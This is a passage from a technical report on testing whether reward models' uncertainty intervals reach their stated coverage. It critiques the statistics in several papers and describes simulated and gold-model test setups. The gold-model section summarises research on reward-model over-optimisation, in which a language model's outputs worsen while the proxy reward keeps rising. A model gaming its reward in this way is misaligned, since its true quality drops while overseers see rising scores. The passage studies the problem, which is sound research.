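For a new pair with feature difference $d$, the 95% interval is $\hat\theta^\top d \pm 1.96\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}$. It is meant to contain the true reward difference with 95% probability, given the prior and the recorded choices. For one fixed gold reward, the interval also has roughly 95% coverage over repeated datasets if the true differences are linear in the features, the Bradley-Terry formula holds, and there are enough comparisons to outweigh the prior. If the true reward depends on something the features leave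 out, more data will shrink the interval around the wrong value.

The weight $w_i$ is the variance of a yes-or-no choice. It peaks at 1/4 when the model gives each response a 50% chance and falls to about 0.05 when one response has a 95% chance. Near-certain comparisons get less weight because the annotator's choice reveals little about the size of the difference in reward. The weights change whenever the estimate of $\theta$ changes, so a system that keeps collecting labels has to recompute the whole sum after each update. *RewardUQ* follows an earlier active-learning method in setting every $w_i$ to 1, which avoids this recomputation.

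Dropping the weights makes the intervals too narrow. No weight exceeds 1/4, so when the prior is negligible, the correct Hessian is at most a quarter of the unweighted one in every direction. Taking inverses reverses the inequality, so the correct variance is at least four times the unweighted variance, and the correct interval is at least twice as wide.

If all the training pairs have the same feature difference, as when many annotators judge one pair, the half-width shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{w}$.

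| True difference | Chance of choosing A | Weight | Half-width without weights, as a share of the correct one | Coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.21 | 0.46 | 63% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.32 | 47% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.21 | 32% |

A developer can widen the intervals again with a multiplier, but no single multiplier will correct them all. In directions where the training data carry no information, both versions of $H$ equal $\lambda$, so the width was already right. In directions where the data dominate, the interval needs to be at least twice as wide.

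As printed, the formulas in *RewardUQ* also treat the prior inconsistently. The loss that determines $\hat\theta$ averages over the $n$ training pairs, while the Hessian sums over them, and both add the same $\lambda$. The centre of the interval therefore corresponds to a prior $n$ times as concentrated as the one used for its width. With about 62,000 pairs, this could pull the estimated differences well towards zero without a matching change in the intervals' width.

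### Epistemic neural networks

We can approximate the posterior of a linear head with one matrix. For larger networks, we can instead draw samples using an *epistemic neural network*, which takes a random index $\zeta$ as an extra input and returns a reward $r(x,y,\zeta)$. Each value of $\zeta$ gives a complete reward function, and the variation across values represents epistemic uncertainty. An ordinary ensemble is the special case in which $\zeta$ is a random choice among $K$ members.

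An interval for the difference between two responses' scores comes from repeatedly drawing an index, scoring both responses with it and subtracting. After 1,000 draws, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences are the ends of a 95% interval. Both responses need the same index in each draw so that their scores are a joint sample and keep their covariance.

A continuous index removes the limit on the number of members with little extra computation, but the interval has its nominal coverage only if the differences follow the right posterior. Minimising the log-loss doesn't ensure that, because a network that ignored $\zeta$ could fit the labels equally well. Designers usually add a fixed random function of $\zeta$, which the trained part learns to offset where it has data. The scale of that function then acts as a prior, so errors in that prior carry over to the intervals.

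### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ* trains and evaluates four uncertainty methods in the same way.

| Method | Where the spread comes from |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of small heads | 20 two-layer networks on a frozen language model |
| Ensemble of LoRA adapters | 8 sets of small, trainable weight changes throughout the language model |
| DPO with dropout | 20 random masks, each switching off part of the final features |
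| Bayesian linear head | The unweighted Laplace posterior |

The language models come from the Qwen3 family and Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of Qwen3 models already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. Each method trains on UltraFeedback, Skywork or Tulu 3 comparisons, and the final evaluation uses RewardBench. The ground truth in RewardBench is a recorded preference, so the comparison contains no coverage figures for rewards.

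In *RewardUQ*, the bounds lie two standard deviations from the mean for the small heads and dropout, and half a standard deviation from it for the Bayesian head. If the posterior were right and the intervals came directly from reward differences, bounds at half a standard deviation would cover only 38% of true differences. But the paper's endpoint intervals can be much wider, so we can't translate either multiplier into a nominal coverage level. *RewardUQ* says the penalty that keeps its ensembles' rewards near zero is crucial, but the parameter search for the small heads switched it off for three of the ten language models.

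A prediction counts as confident if the two single-score intervals don't overlap, which is the same as the endpoint interval for the difference excluding zero. The main ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ the confident ones among them. The score is

$$\frac{C_T}{T+0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F+0.2T}.$$

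With 800 correct predictions, 400 of them confident, and 200 wrong ones, 40 of them confident, the score is 0.48 − 0.11 = 0.37.

The Bayesian head had the highest score in most settings but scored lower than the small heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the uncertainty method. Both methods that keep the language model frozen did much better on Skywork models than on plain Qwen3. On plain Qwen3, the two methods that tune the whole model did better than the frozen ones. Gains leveled off as models grew, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in the larger models.

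The paper calls its test of the bounds the *expected bound calibration error*. With pairs binned by their lower probability bound, the formula is

$$\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\max(L_m - f_m,\, 0),$$

where $n_m$ is the number of pairs in bin $m$, $n$ is the total, $L_m$ is the average lower bound, and $f_m$ is the observed frequency with which annotators preferred the response. Each pair also enters in reverse order, which makes the corresponding error for upper bounds identical.

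The errors below 0.01 quoted earlier come from Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback. Across all experiments, the error was usually below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. The low errors are partly due to the parameter search, which discarded settings with an error above 0.01 on validation data.

In the earlier example, averaging over two hidden kinds of pair hid a complete failure of coverage. The bound error can also be small at zero coverage when all pairs in a bin are alike. If every lower bound is 6 and every true difference is 5, the corresponding probabilities are 99.75% and 99.33%, so the error is only 0.004 although each interval misses by a full unit of reward. The error also weights each bin by its size, so if 4% of pairs have a lower bound that is 20 percentage points too high, they add only 0.008.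 And because the formula penalises only bounds on the wrong side of the observed frequency, very wide intervals can easily get a low error.

### Turning a prediction about labels into a claim about rewards

Conformal methods guarantee coverage of a recorded outcome, even if the model is poor, as long as new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. For comparisons, the outcome is the annotator's choice, so a prediction set containing only "A" is consistent with a reward difference of either 2 or 20.

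In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu and colleagues convert such sets into sets of reward differences. They fit a pilot DPO model on one part of the data. On another part, they score each choice an annotator made by the negative log-probability the model gave it. For a new pair, the prediction set includes every choice whose score is no higher than a threshold, which they pick so that the set misses the annotator's choice with probability at most $\gamma$. They then keep every reward difference under which the annotator's choice would fall in that set with probability at least $1-\gamma/\alpha$. If the preference model is right, the kept differences include the true one with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

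With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the required probability is 75%. A set containing only A therefore keeps the differences for which $\sigma(r_A - r_B) \ge 0.75$, which means

$$r_A - r_B \;\ge\; \log\frac{\alpha-\gamma}{\gamma} = \log 3 \approx 1.10.$$

A set containing only B gives a reward difference of at most −1.10. If the set contains both choices, every reward difference passes, so the method returns the whole line. It also returns the whole line if the set is empty.

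The method misses the true difference on at most 20% of pairs. Whenever it misses, the annotator's choice has more than a 25% chance of falling outside the prediction set. If it missed on more than 20% of pairs, choices would fall outside the set more than 5% of the time, which contradicts the conformal guarantee.

Lowering $\gamma$ makes a single-choice set imply a larger minimum reward difference, but more sets will contain both choices. At $\gamma = 0.10$, a set containing only A implies just that A's reward is no lower than B's. At 0.02, it implies that A's reward is at least 2.20 higher. Single-choice sets put no upper limit on the difference, so they can't distinguish a modest preference from a very large one.

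In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the model predicted 70% every time, while half the true probabilities were 90% and half were 50%. Annotators contradict the model on 30% of pairs. To miss at most 5% of choices, the conformal method must include both choices for every pair, so it always returns the whole line. Coverage rises from zero to 100%, but the sets contain no information.

Experiments on human comparisons suggest that sets containing both choices can be common. Liu and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and formed prediction sets with a nominal coverage of 90%. The sets contained the annotator's choice 89% of the time. At an accuracy near 60%, the threshold has to be loose enough that no set is empty, so the average set size of 1.66 implies that about two thirds of the sets must have contained both choices. A more accurate model would leave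 fewer pairs undecided, but no model can avoid undecided pairs when people split evenly.

The guarantee weakens if the preference model is wrong. Let $\Delta$ be the average total variation distance between the true choice probabilities and those that the true rewards imply, which for two responses is just the gap between the two probabilities. The bound on the chance of a miss becomes

$$\alpha\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\gamma}\right).$$

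With the same settings, an average gap of 5 percentage points raises the bound from 20% to 40%, and a gap of 20 points raises it to 100%, which guarantees nothing. A single pair never causes such a gap, because any probability between 0 and 1 corresponds to some reward difference, but a gap can arise when one reward function has to fit many pairs. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A, three equal rewards would predict 50% for every pair and be off by 20 points each time. When an experimenter draws the labels from a gold reward with the Bradley-Terry formula, $\Delta$ is zero.

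Liu and colleagues also measured coverage against known rewards. They took prompts from Nectar, a dataset of ranked responses, assigned rewards to six responses per prompt, and simulated rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two responses. With $\alpha = 0.30$ and $\gamma = 0.10$, the prediction sets contained the simulated ranking in 90.17% of cases, almost exactly the guaranteed 90%. The reward sets contained the known rewards in 97.50% of cases, well above the guaranteed 70%.

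There is so much room because the proof allows for the worst case, in which every miss only just crosses the threshold and all other pairs have no risk of an unexpected choice. The reported results include the size of the ranking sets, about 53 of 720 possible rankings, but not the size of the reward sets, so we can't tell how informative the reward sets were. Swapping two neighbouring responses in 10% of rankings left ranking coverage unchanged and raised reward coverage slightly to 97.99%. But the pilot and calibration data contained the same swaps, so the ranking sets had grown to about 57 rankings, and the experiment didn't test a preference model that fails only on new data.

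### Intervals for a recorded score

The quantile-based reward model of Pan and colleagues avoids the conversion by learning from ratings. The network predicts quantiles of a response's rating and uses the median as the reward. Neighbouring quantiles divide the scale into $K$ segments, each of which should contain the rating with probability $1/K$. For each set-aside response, the method finds the shortest block of one segment, then of two, and so on, until the block contains the actual rating, and records the number of segments. It sorts these counts, picks the one that covers the desired share of ratings, and uses the shortest block with that many segments as the interval for a new response.

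The marginal theorem states that

$$P\bigl(R \in I(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $X$ is a prompt and response and $R$ is its recorded score: helpfulness in HelpSteer, the overall score in UltraFeedback, or the severity level in PKU-SafeRLHF. Reward differences and the Bradley-Terry formula don't appear in the theorem. A second theorem promises coverage for nearly every individual response, but only in the limit of unlimited calibration data, and only if the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones and each response's ratings have a single peak.

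The proof of the marginal theorem assumes not only the exchangeability that the theorem requires but also that each block contains the shorter ones. Suppose the four segments have widths 1, 5, 2 and 2. The shortest single segment is the first, but the shortest pair is the last two. A rating in the first segment has a count of one, yet an interval of two segments misses it. A tester would have to check that the blocks are nested, or force them to be.

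A rating interval includes the randomness of individual ratings. If annotators rate a response 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, a 90% interval must stretch from 2 to 4 even with unlimited data, while an interval for the average rating could shrink to a point at 3. We can combine two 90% rating intervals into an interval for the difference between two ratings, with coverage of at least 80%, but it is still in rating points and includes the noise in both ratings. Comparing it with a gold reward difference would require a separate assumption about how ratings relate to rewards.

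Pan and colleagues don't report empirical coverage, even for ratings. They rank test responses by interval width and measure prediction error on the half with the narrowest intervals. On HelpSteer, their method explained 54.3% of the variance in that half, against 52.7% for the best alternatives. Because the widths are used only for ranking, making every interval ten times as wide wouldn't change the 54.3% figure.

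## Known reward functions as ground truth

When the gold reward is a known formula, a computer can draw a new set of labels in a fraction of a second. Experimenters can therefore repeat the whole experiment thousands of times and measure coverage by its statistical definition, which is based on repeated experiments.

### The procedure

1. Choose a gold reward and a rule that turns reward differences into choices, normally the Bradley-Terry formula.
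2. Fix a set of test pairs and calculate the gold difference $\Delta_j$ for each pair $j$.
3. Draw $n$ training prompts with two responses each. For each pair, calculate the probability that A wins, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and record a win for A if the number is below that probability.
4. Fit the proxy to these labels alone.
5. Form an interval for each test difference and note whether it contains $\Delta_j$.
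6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with fresh data, $M$ times in all.

If $I_j(D_m)$ is the interval for pair $j$ from dataset $m$, the empirical coverage for that pair is

$$\hat C_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\Delta_j \in I_j(D_m)\bigr].$$

A method for computing 95% confidence intervals should produce intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time when that value stays fixed and new data are collected repeatedly. The intervals vary because the labels vary, and step 6 reproduces that variation directly. The experimenter should also redraw anything else random in the method each time, such as the random seeds of an ensemble.

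Hits counted over a thousand test pairs aren't independent if they all come from a single fit. Suppose the reward is an unknown weight times the length of the response in hundreds of words, and the true weight is 0.5. If one dataset gives an interval of 0.55 to 0.90 for the weight, the interval for the difference in reward between two responses 200 words apart runs from 1.1 to 1.8 and misses the true difference of 1.0. Every other test pair misses as well. Another dataset might give 0.30 to 0.65, and then every pair hits. Coverage measured from a single fit can only be 0% or 100% here, even if the method is perfect. With more weights, the hits and misses cluster less tightly, but they still depend on the same fitted model.

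### A simulated reward with simulated annotators

Liu, Lu and Sun followed this procedure in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. Their prompt is a single random number $s$ and each response is a random number $a$. The gold reward is

$$r^*(s,a) = \tfrac14 s^2a + \tfrac12 a^2 s + \tfrac13 as.$$

Each comparison also has an annotator, described by a number $x$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The annotator prefers A with probability $\sigma\bigl(k(x)(r_A - r_B)\bigr)$, where $k(x) = x + \tfrac13x^2 + \tfrac12x^3$ measures how reliably the annotator's choices follow the reward. Because $k(x)$ always has the same sign as $x$, half of the simulated annotators tend to choose the worse response. Their labels are still informative because the fitted model receives $x$ as an input.

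The method estimates the three reward weights $\theta$ and the coefficients $\gamma$ of $x^2$ and $x^3$. It fixes the coefficient of $x$ at 1, since otherwise doubling every reward and halving $k$ would give the same probabilities. With $\phi$ for the features of a response and $\mathcal I$ for the blocks of the information matrix (the expected second derivatives of the average log-loss), the variance of an estimated reward is approximately

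$$\frac1n\,\phi^\top\bigl(\mathcal I_{\theta\theta} - \mathcal I_{\theta\gamma}\,\mathcal I_{\gamma\gamma}^{-1}\,\mathcal I_{\gamma\theta}\bigr)^{-1}\phi.$$

The subtracted term is the information about the reward lost because the annotators' coefficients are also unknown. Leaving it out would make the intervals too narrow whenever the reward and coefficient estimates are correlated.

Across 2,000 trials, the 95% intervals for the parameters contained the true values 95.8% of the time with 200 comparisons, 94.8% with 400 and 95.2% with 600. Liu, Lu and Sun then measured coverage for the reward at four points.

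| $(s, a)$ | True reward | Coverage, n = 200 | n = 400 | n = 600 | Average interval length, n = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/4) | 0.07 | 0.943 | 0.923 | 0.951 | 0.22 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 0.18 | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.953 | 0.42 |
| (1, 1/4) | 0.18 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.949 | 0.49 |
| (1, 1/2) | 0.42 | 0.917 | 0.923 | 0.953 | 0.92 |

Liu, Lu and Sun conclude that these rates align well with the nominal level, which is true at 600 comparisons but not at 400. If they used 2,000 trials here as well, a correct 95% interval should miss about 100 times, with a standard error of about 10. A coverage of 0.922 means 156 misses, more than five standard errors too many. Even with only 500 trials, the gap would be nearly three standard errors.

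However, the intervals at the four points probably miss on the same datasets, because they come from the same fits and the points' feature vectors have similar directions, so these are not four separate failures. The parameter coverage is consistent with the shortfall, because it is an average over several parameters and the reward intervals also depend on the covariances between the weights.

Small samples may not fully explain the shortfall. Errors in the coverage of such intervals usually shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so a shortfall of 0.028 at 400 comparisons should still be about 0.019 at 600, but it disappears. At two points, coverage is also better with 200 comparisons than with 400. Another possible cause is incomplete convergence in some trials, because the fitting algorithm starts from random values and is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

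The intervals are also wide. With 600 comparisons, half the average interval length is larger than the true reward at every point, so an interval of average length centred on the true reward would include zero.

All three features in this simulation are zero when $a = 0$, so that response has zero reward for every prompt, whatever the weights. Each "reward" in the table is therefore the difference in reward between a response and $a = 0$, so its coverage is meaningful even though comparisons can't determine single rewards. Features taken from a language model generally aren't all zero for any response, so the same formula applied to real text gives intervals for scores with an arbitrary offset.

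### An interval without the covariance

Liu, Lu and Sun calculate the variance of the difference between two responses' estimated rewards by adding the two variances and leaving out the covariance. They argue that the responses are independent, given the prompt, because two different language models wrote them. But this uncertainty comes from the fitted weights, which both rewards share, so the covariance matters regardless of how the responses were generated.

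If the two responses have identical features, the difference between their rewards is exactly zero, yet the formula gives an interval $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the interval for either reward. When the features are opposed, the formula's interval is too narrow. In the simulated world at $s = 1$, for example, the responses $a = 1/4$ and $a = -1/4$ have the features (0.25, 0.06, 0.25) and (−0.25, 0.06, −0.25). The errors in their rewards are nearly equal and opposite, as in the earlier example about length, so the coverage of the difference should again be close to 83%.

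The paper also gives a formula for dependent responses, which adds the two standard deviations before squaring. The formula is safe for any covariance, but it gives the same worst case as combining the endpoints of two single-score intervals.

Two examples on real text suggest that the missing covariance could matter a lot. Liu, Lu and Sun fitted their model to PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people, then compared responses from two chatbots. The estimated difference was 0.02 for a film review, with an interval of −1.14 to 1.18, and 1.55 for a cocktail recipe, with an interval of 0.38 to 2.71. Both intervals extend about 1.16 either side of the estimate, although the texts have little in common. One explanation is that a component shared by nearly all texts dominates the variance of each score. If so, that component would largely cancel when one score is subtracted from another, and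 the correct intervals would be much narrower. Measuring coverage for pairs of responses in the simulation could have tested this, but coverage was measured only for parameters and single rewards.

### Strengths of chatbots and other competitors

Simulating rankings is simpler, because each competitor has one strength instead of a reward for every response. For their chatbot rankings, Chiang and colleagues drew each strength from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/2, which puts most values near 0 or 1. Strengths differ by at most 1, so the best chatbot beats the worst at most 73% of the time. They generated votes, computed intervals and repeated this 20 times. Coverage centred on the nominal level for every number of chatbots they tried, and the intervals grew wider as they added chatbots.

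Twenty trials are enough to catch a large error in coverage but not much more. On average, an interval with 92% coverage would miss a given chatbot's strength 1.6 times in twenty trials, and a correct 95% interval would miss it once. Averaging over chatbots helps less than it seems to, because the method measures every strength relative to the same reference chatbot, so an error in the reference shifts all of them together.

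Chiang and colleagues also replayed 213,576 real votes, treating the strengths fitted to the full dataset as the truth. Coverage was 100% for intervals widened to contain all the strengths at once. They warn that this result means less than the simulated one. The target is itself estimated from the same votes, so an estimate from a large sample of them will be close to it even if both are far from the real strengths.

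With many more repetitions, a simulation can expose much smaller errors. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, extends the formula to include circumstances of each comparison, such as which team plays at home:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j + z_{ij}^\top\gamma).$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the strength of competitor $i$, $z_{ij}$ describes the circumstances and $\gamma$ measures their effect. In a preference dataset, $z_{ij}$ might record which response the annotator saw first.

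Adding competitors doesn't make the bias in estimates of $\gamma$ negligible relative to their standard error. If each pair of $n$ competitors meets once, about $n^2/2$ comparisons inform $\gamma$, but only about $n$ inform each strength. The standard error of $\gamma$ therefore shrinks like $1/n$, and those of the strengths only like $1/\sqrt n$. Errors in the many estimated strengths bias the estimate of $\gamma$ by an amount that also shrinks like $1/n$, so the ratio of bias to standard error stays about the same. Econometricians call this the incidental parameter problem. Yan's correction estimates the bias from the fitted model and subtracts it.

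The main simulation used 100 or 200 competitors and 10,000 repetitions of each setting. Before the correction, coverage for $\gamma$ was below 95% in all 32 cases and averaged 94.3%. Afterwards it averaged 95.0%. With 10,000 repetitions, the standard error of one coverage figure is about 0.2 percentage points, which is small enough to show this improvement, but 2,000 repetitions of a single setting would have left it in doubt. In a smaller design with 30 competitors who met four times each, the correction made little difference and sometimes moved coverage further from 95%.

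Differences between competitors' strengths are closer to what a reward model estimates. Interval coverage for these differences was near 95% when every pair of competitors met, but it fell in a design with about 100 competitors and 30 circumstance variables where Yan allowed only some pairs to meet.

| Share of pairs that meet | Comparisons per parameter (approx.) | Coverage of differences |
|---|---|---|
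| 10% | 4 | 87–89% |
| 30% | 12 | 93–94% |
| 50% | 19 | 94–95% |
| 70% | 27 | 94–95% |

The model was correct in every row, so the shortfall comes from having too little data for the number of unknowns. Reward models can easily have the same problem. Liu, Lu and Sun had between 40 and 120 comparisons per parameter in their simulation, but their PRISM model has 2,048 reward weights and about 34,000 training comparisons, or roughly 16 per parameter. Larger language models have longer feature vectors. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. The number of comparisons per parameter is a crude guide, since a penalty on the weights or strongly correlated features can change how much data a model needs. Still, results from a simulation with five parameters are weak evidence about intervals from a model with two thousand.

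### Drawing the truth from a prior

For a reward posterior, the experimenter can draw a new truth in each repetition. Talts and colleagues set out this method, building on work by Cook, Gelman and Rubin, in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018). For a reward model, each repetition has four steps:

1. Draw a gold reward function from the prior.
2. Draw labels from that gold reward.
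3. Compute the posterior from the labels and draw $L$ reward functions from it.
4. For a chosen test pair, count how many of the $L$ differences are smaller than the gold difference.

If the software computes the posterior correctly, this count, the *rank*, is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $L$. This is because, given the labels, the gold reward follows the posterior by definition, so the gold difference is exchangeable with the $L$ sampled differences. The range of 39 draws therefore contains the gold difference in exactly 95% of repetitions.

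The histogram of ranks checks every nominal level at once, and its shape suggests the fault. *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025) describes the two main patterns. A hump in the middle means that the posterior is too wide, and peaks at both ends mean that it is too narrow. If the sampled differences are systematically too high, low ranks occur too often.

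The Laplace posterior without weights, described in the last section, would produce peaks at both ends of the rank distribution. If its standard deviation is half the correct one, as happens when preferences are evenly split and the prior is negligible, the lowest and highest twentieths of the ranks would each hold about 21% of the repetitions instead of 5%.

A uniform histogram does not show that the software used the labels. Software that ignored them and returned draws from the prior would also produce a uniform histogram, because the gold reward is itself a draw from the prior. Its intervals would have the right coverage but be useless, so interval width has to be checked here too.

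The method also averages coverage over the prior, and this average can differ a lot from the coverage at any one true reward. Suppose the prior for a reward difference is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the labels amount to one normally distributed measurement $y$ with standard error 1. The posterior then has mean $y/2$ and standard deviation 0.71, so the 95% interval is $y/2 \pm 1.39$. If the true difference is $\Delta$, the centre of the interval has mean $\Delta/2$ and standard deviation 0.5, which gives the coverage in the middle column below. The last column repeats the calculation for a standard error of 0.2.

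| True difference | Coverage, standard error 1 | Coverage, standard error 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 95% |
| 1 | 96% | 95% |
| 2 | 78% | 94% |
| 3 | 41% | 91% |

Coverage averaged over the prior is exactly 95% in both columns. In the middle column, the prior pulls every estimate halfway to zero, which raises coverage when the true difference is small and lowers it when the difference is large. Differences beyond 2 make up less than 5% of the draws from the prior, so their poor coverage barely affects the average.

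A Bayesian interval isn't meant to have its stated coverage for each true reward function separately, but a developer has only one set of annotators, with one set of preferences. If many of their pairs are clear-cut, with reward differences of 2 or 3, the intervals from a posterior that passes simulation-based calibration could still miss most of the differences that matter. A tester can check for this with little effort by fixing the gold reward at a few plausible functions, including some that are unlikely under the prior, and running the ordinary procedure for each.

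### When the fitted model contains the truth

In the simulations so far, the fitted model has the same form as the process that produced the labels. Liu, Lu and Sun's proxy receives exactly the three features that determine the gold reward, and it uses the correct formula for the annotators' labels. With enough data, its estimates must approach the true values. The test is still useful, because a method that fails under such favourable conditions can hardly be trusted under worse ones. It can reveal mistakes in the algebra, a sample that is too small or an algorithm that stops too soon, and some of the intervals discussed in this report have these faults.

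A method can pass this check in simulation even if its model doesn't suit human preferences. For PRISM, Liu, Lu and Sun compute intervals by assuming that people's rewards are a weighted sum of 2,048 numbers from OPT-1.3B, an older language model. People may care about something those numbers leave out, such as whether a citation is real. The simulation can't reveal this problem because its rewards depend only on the features the model uses.

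Testing the model as well requires labels from a process that the proxy can't represent. One way to get them is to generate labels using a feature that the proxy leaves out. Yan generated comparisons with two circumstance variables and fitted three models, with both variables, one or neither. Standardised errors in the strengths followed the normal distribution when the model was correct. With a variable missing, the estimates of non-zero strengths were too high, and the bias grew with the number of missing variables and with the strength itself. In a related simulation, the largest error of the model without the variable stopped falling as competitors were added.

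Yan shows these results as plots, but the effect of bias on coverage is easy to calculate. If an estimate is biased by one standard error, the coverage of a 95% interval drops to 83%. Quadrupling the data halves the standard error but doesn't change the bias, so coverage drops to 48%. With sixteen times the original data, it drops to 2%. Because more data improves coverage when the model is correct but worsens it when the model is wrong, running the simulation at several sample sizes helps to show whether poor coverage comes from too little data or a wrong model.

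The experimenter can also change how annotators choose. Suppose half of them follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the other half guess at random, but the model is fitted without distinguishing the two groups. For a gold difference of 2.2, the first group chooses A 90% of the time and the second 50%. The overall rate is 70%, which corresponds to a fitted difference of 0.85, or 39% of the gold value. A gold difference of 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.25, or 49% of the gold value, so no single rescaling of the rewards can correct both estimates.

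Some statistical corrections for a wrong Bradley-Terry formula still produce intervals that can miss the true strengths. Chiang and colleagues use a "sandwich" estimate of the variance, which is calculated from the observed spread of the log-loss gradients and remains valid in large samples when the formula is wrong. The resulting intervals cover the strengths that fit the votes best, which may not be the true ones. In the example with guessing annotators, a sandwich interval for one pair would contain the best-fitting difference of 0.85 about 95% of the time and, with enough labels, almost never contain the gold difference of 2.2. A tester who counts hits against the best-fitting value will report excellent coverage, so the count has to use the gold difference.

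A harder problem is that the experimenter decides how wrong the model is, and can get almost any coverage between zero and 95% by changing the importance of the hidden feature. The coverage is informative about real reward models only if the hidden feature resembles what they miss, and there is little reason to expect this when the reward formula is written by hand.

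## A larger reward model as ground truth

A trained reward model used as the gold reward scores real responses to real prompts. A smaller proxy will score some of them incorrectly, for reasons the experimenters did not build in.

### From one proxy to an ensemble

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this setup to study *over-optimisation*, in which a language model's responses get worse while the reward model's scores for them keep rising. Tracking this with human judges would have taken a very large number of comparisons, so a larger reward model replaced them.

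Gao and colleagues' gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained on human comparisons. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A language model wrote two responses to each prompt, the gold model scored both, and they always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred, which is called *hard labelling*. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept 10% for validation.

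After the experiments, they put the scores on comparable scales. They shifted each model's scores so that the starting language model had an average reward of zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. They also multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, because hard labels don't record how strongly the gold model prefers one response. They chose the constant that minimised the log-loss on a validation set of *soft labels*, which give the gold model's preference probability instead of a winner.

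The main result was that the gold reward first rose and then fell as optimisation against the proxy continued. The experiment didn't require intervals. Hard labels and later rescaling were also harmless in best-of-N selection, because multiplying all of a proxy's scores by a positive constant doesn't change which response scores highest.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the setup with open models and replaced the single proxy with an ensemble. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. An ensemble usually had five members, all trained on the same 46,000 comparisons. They differed only in the random starting weights of their output heads and the order of their training data.

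Annotators often disagree, so Coste and colleagues ran experiments with the gold labels intact and with 25% of them flipped. They combined the ensemble members' scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 responses, the two cautious rules (the last two) showed no over-optimisation with or without label noise, while the mean did when labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold reward over single proxies by up to about 30% without noise and 75% with it. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model to prevent over-optimisation.

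These gains show that the members' disagreement helps in choosing responses, but not that it is the right size. The variance penalty's adjustable weight can compensate if every interval is too narrow by the same factor, and most reasonable weights worked well.

### A gold model without scores

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, use a *generative reward model* as the gold model. It reads two responses and writes a verdict, "A" or "B", instead of scoring each response. They trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes as the preferences. Its verdicts matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used it to label about 21,800 more pairs, on which they trained proxies of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

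The experiment compared proxies that reason before giving a verdict with proxies that answer directly. The reasoning proxies agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. But when the proxies were used to train language models to write, the direct proxies led to the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight settings.

A gold model of this kind gives no reward differences for the intervals to cover. A tester could convert the probability that it writes "A" to *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, log-odds equal the reward difference. But a model that judges each pair separately might give log-odds of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1.5 for A over C. No three rewards have those differences, so a proxy that scores each response would be wrong about at least one pair however much data it had.

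Raychev and colleagues compute numerical ratings for versions of the trained language models, not for individual responses. They fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each judge's verdicts, with one version's rating fixed at zero, and warn that ratings from separate fits can't simply be subtracted. In one run, the rating from the proxy's verdicts rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the rating from the gold model's verdicts fell from 803 to 502. The 1,470-point gap between the final ratings is meaningless because each fit has its own zero point, but the changes within each fit can be interpreted. On this Elo scale, where 174 points equal one unit of log-odds, those changes imply that the proxy would prefer the later version 72% of the time and the gold model only 15% of the time. Offsets cause the same problem when comparing reward models, and the remedy is also to take differences within each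 model first.

The study's 95% intervals come from resampling the recorded verdicts 200 times. For the 4-billion-parameter models, the gap in peak rating between direct and reasoning proxies was 135 points, with an interval from 49 to 241. Raychev and colleagues stress that these intervals leave out variation from retraining with new seeds or generating new stories. If another training run could easily have changed the gap by 200 points, the interval would be too narrow to support a claim about the two methods in general, even if it described these runs correctly.

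### Turning the setup into a coverage test

A coverage test needs a gold model that gives scores, plus more repetition than either scoring experiment used.

1. Generate at least two responses to each prompt and score them all with the gold model. Divide the prompts into training, validation and test sets, so that no test prompt appears in training.
2. Choose a *temperature* $T$, which sets how noisy the labels will be. For a pair with gold scores $g_A$ and $g_B$, the target is $\Delta = (g_A - g_B)/T$.
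3. Draw one label for each training pair, with A winning with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$.
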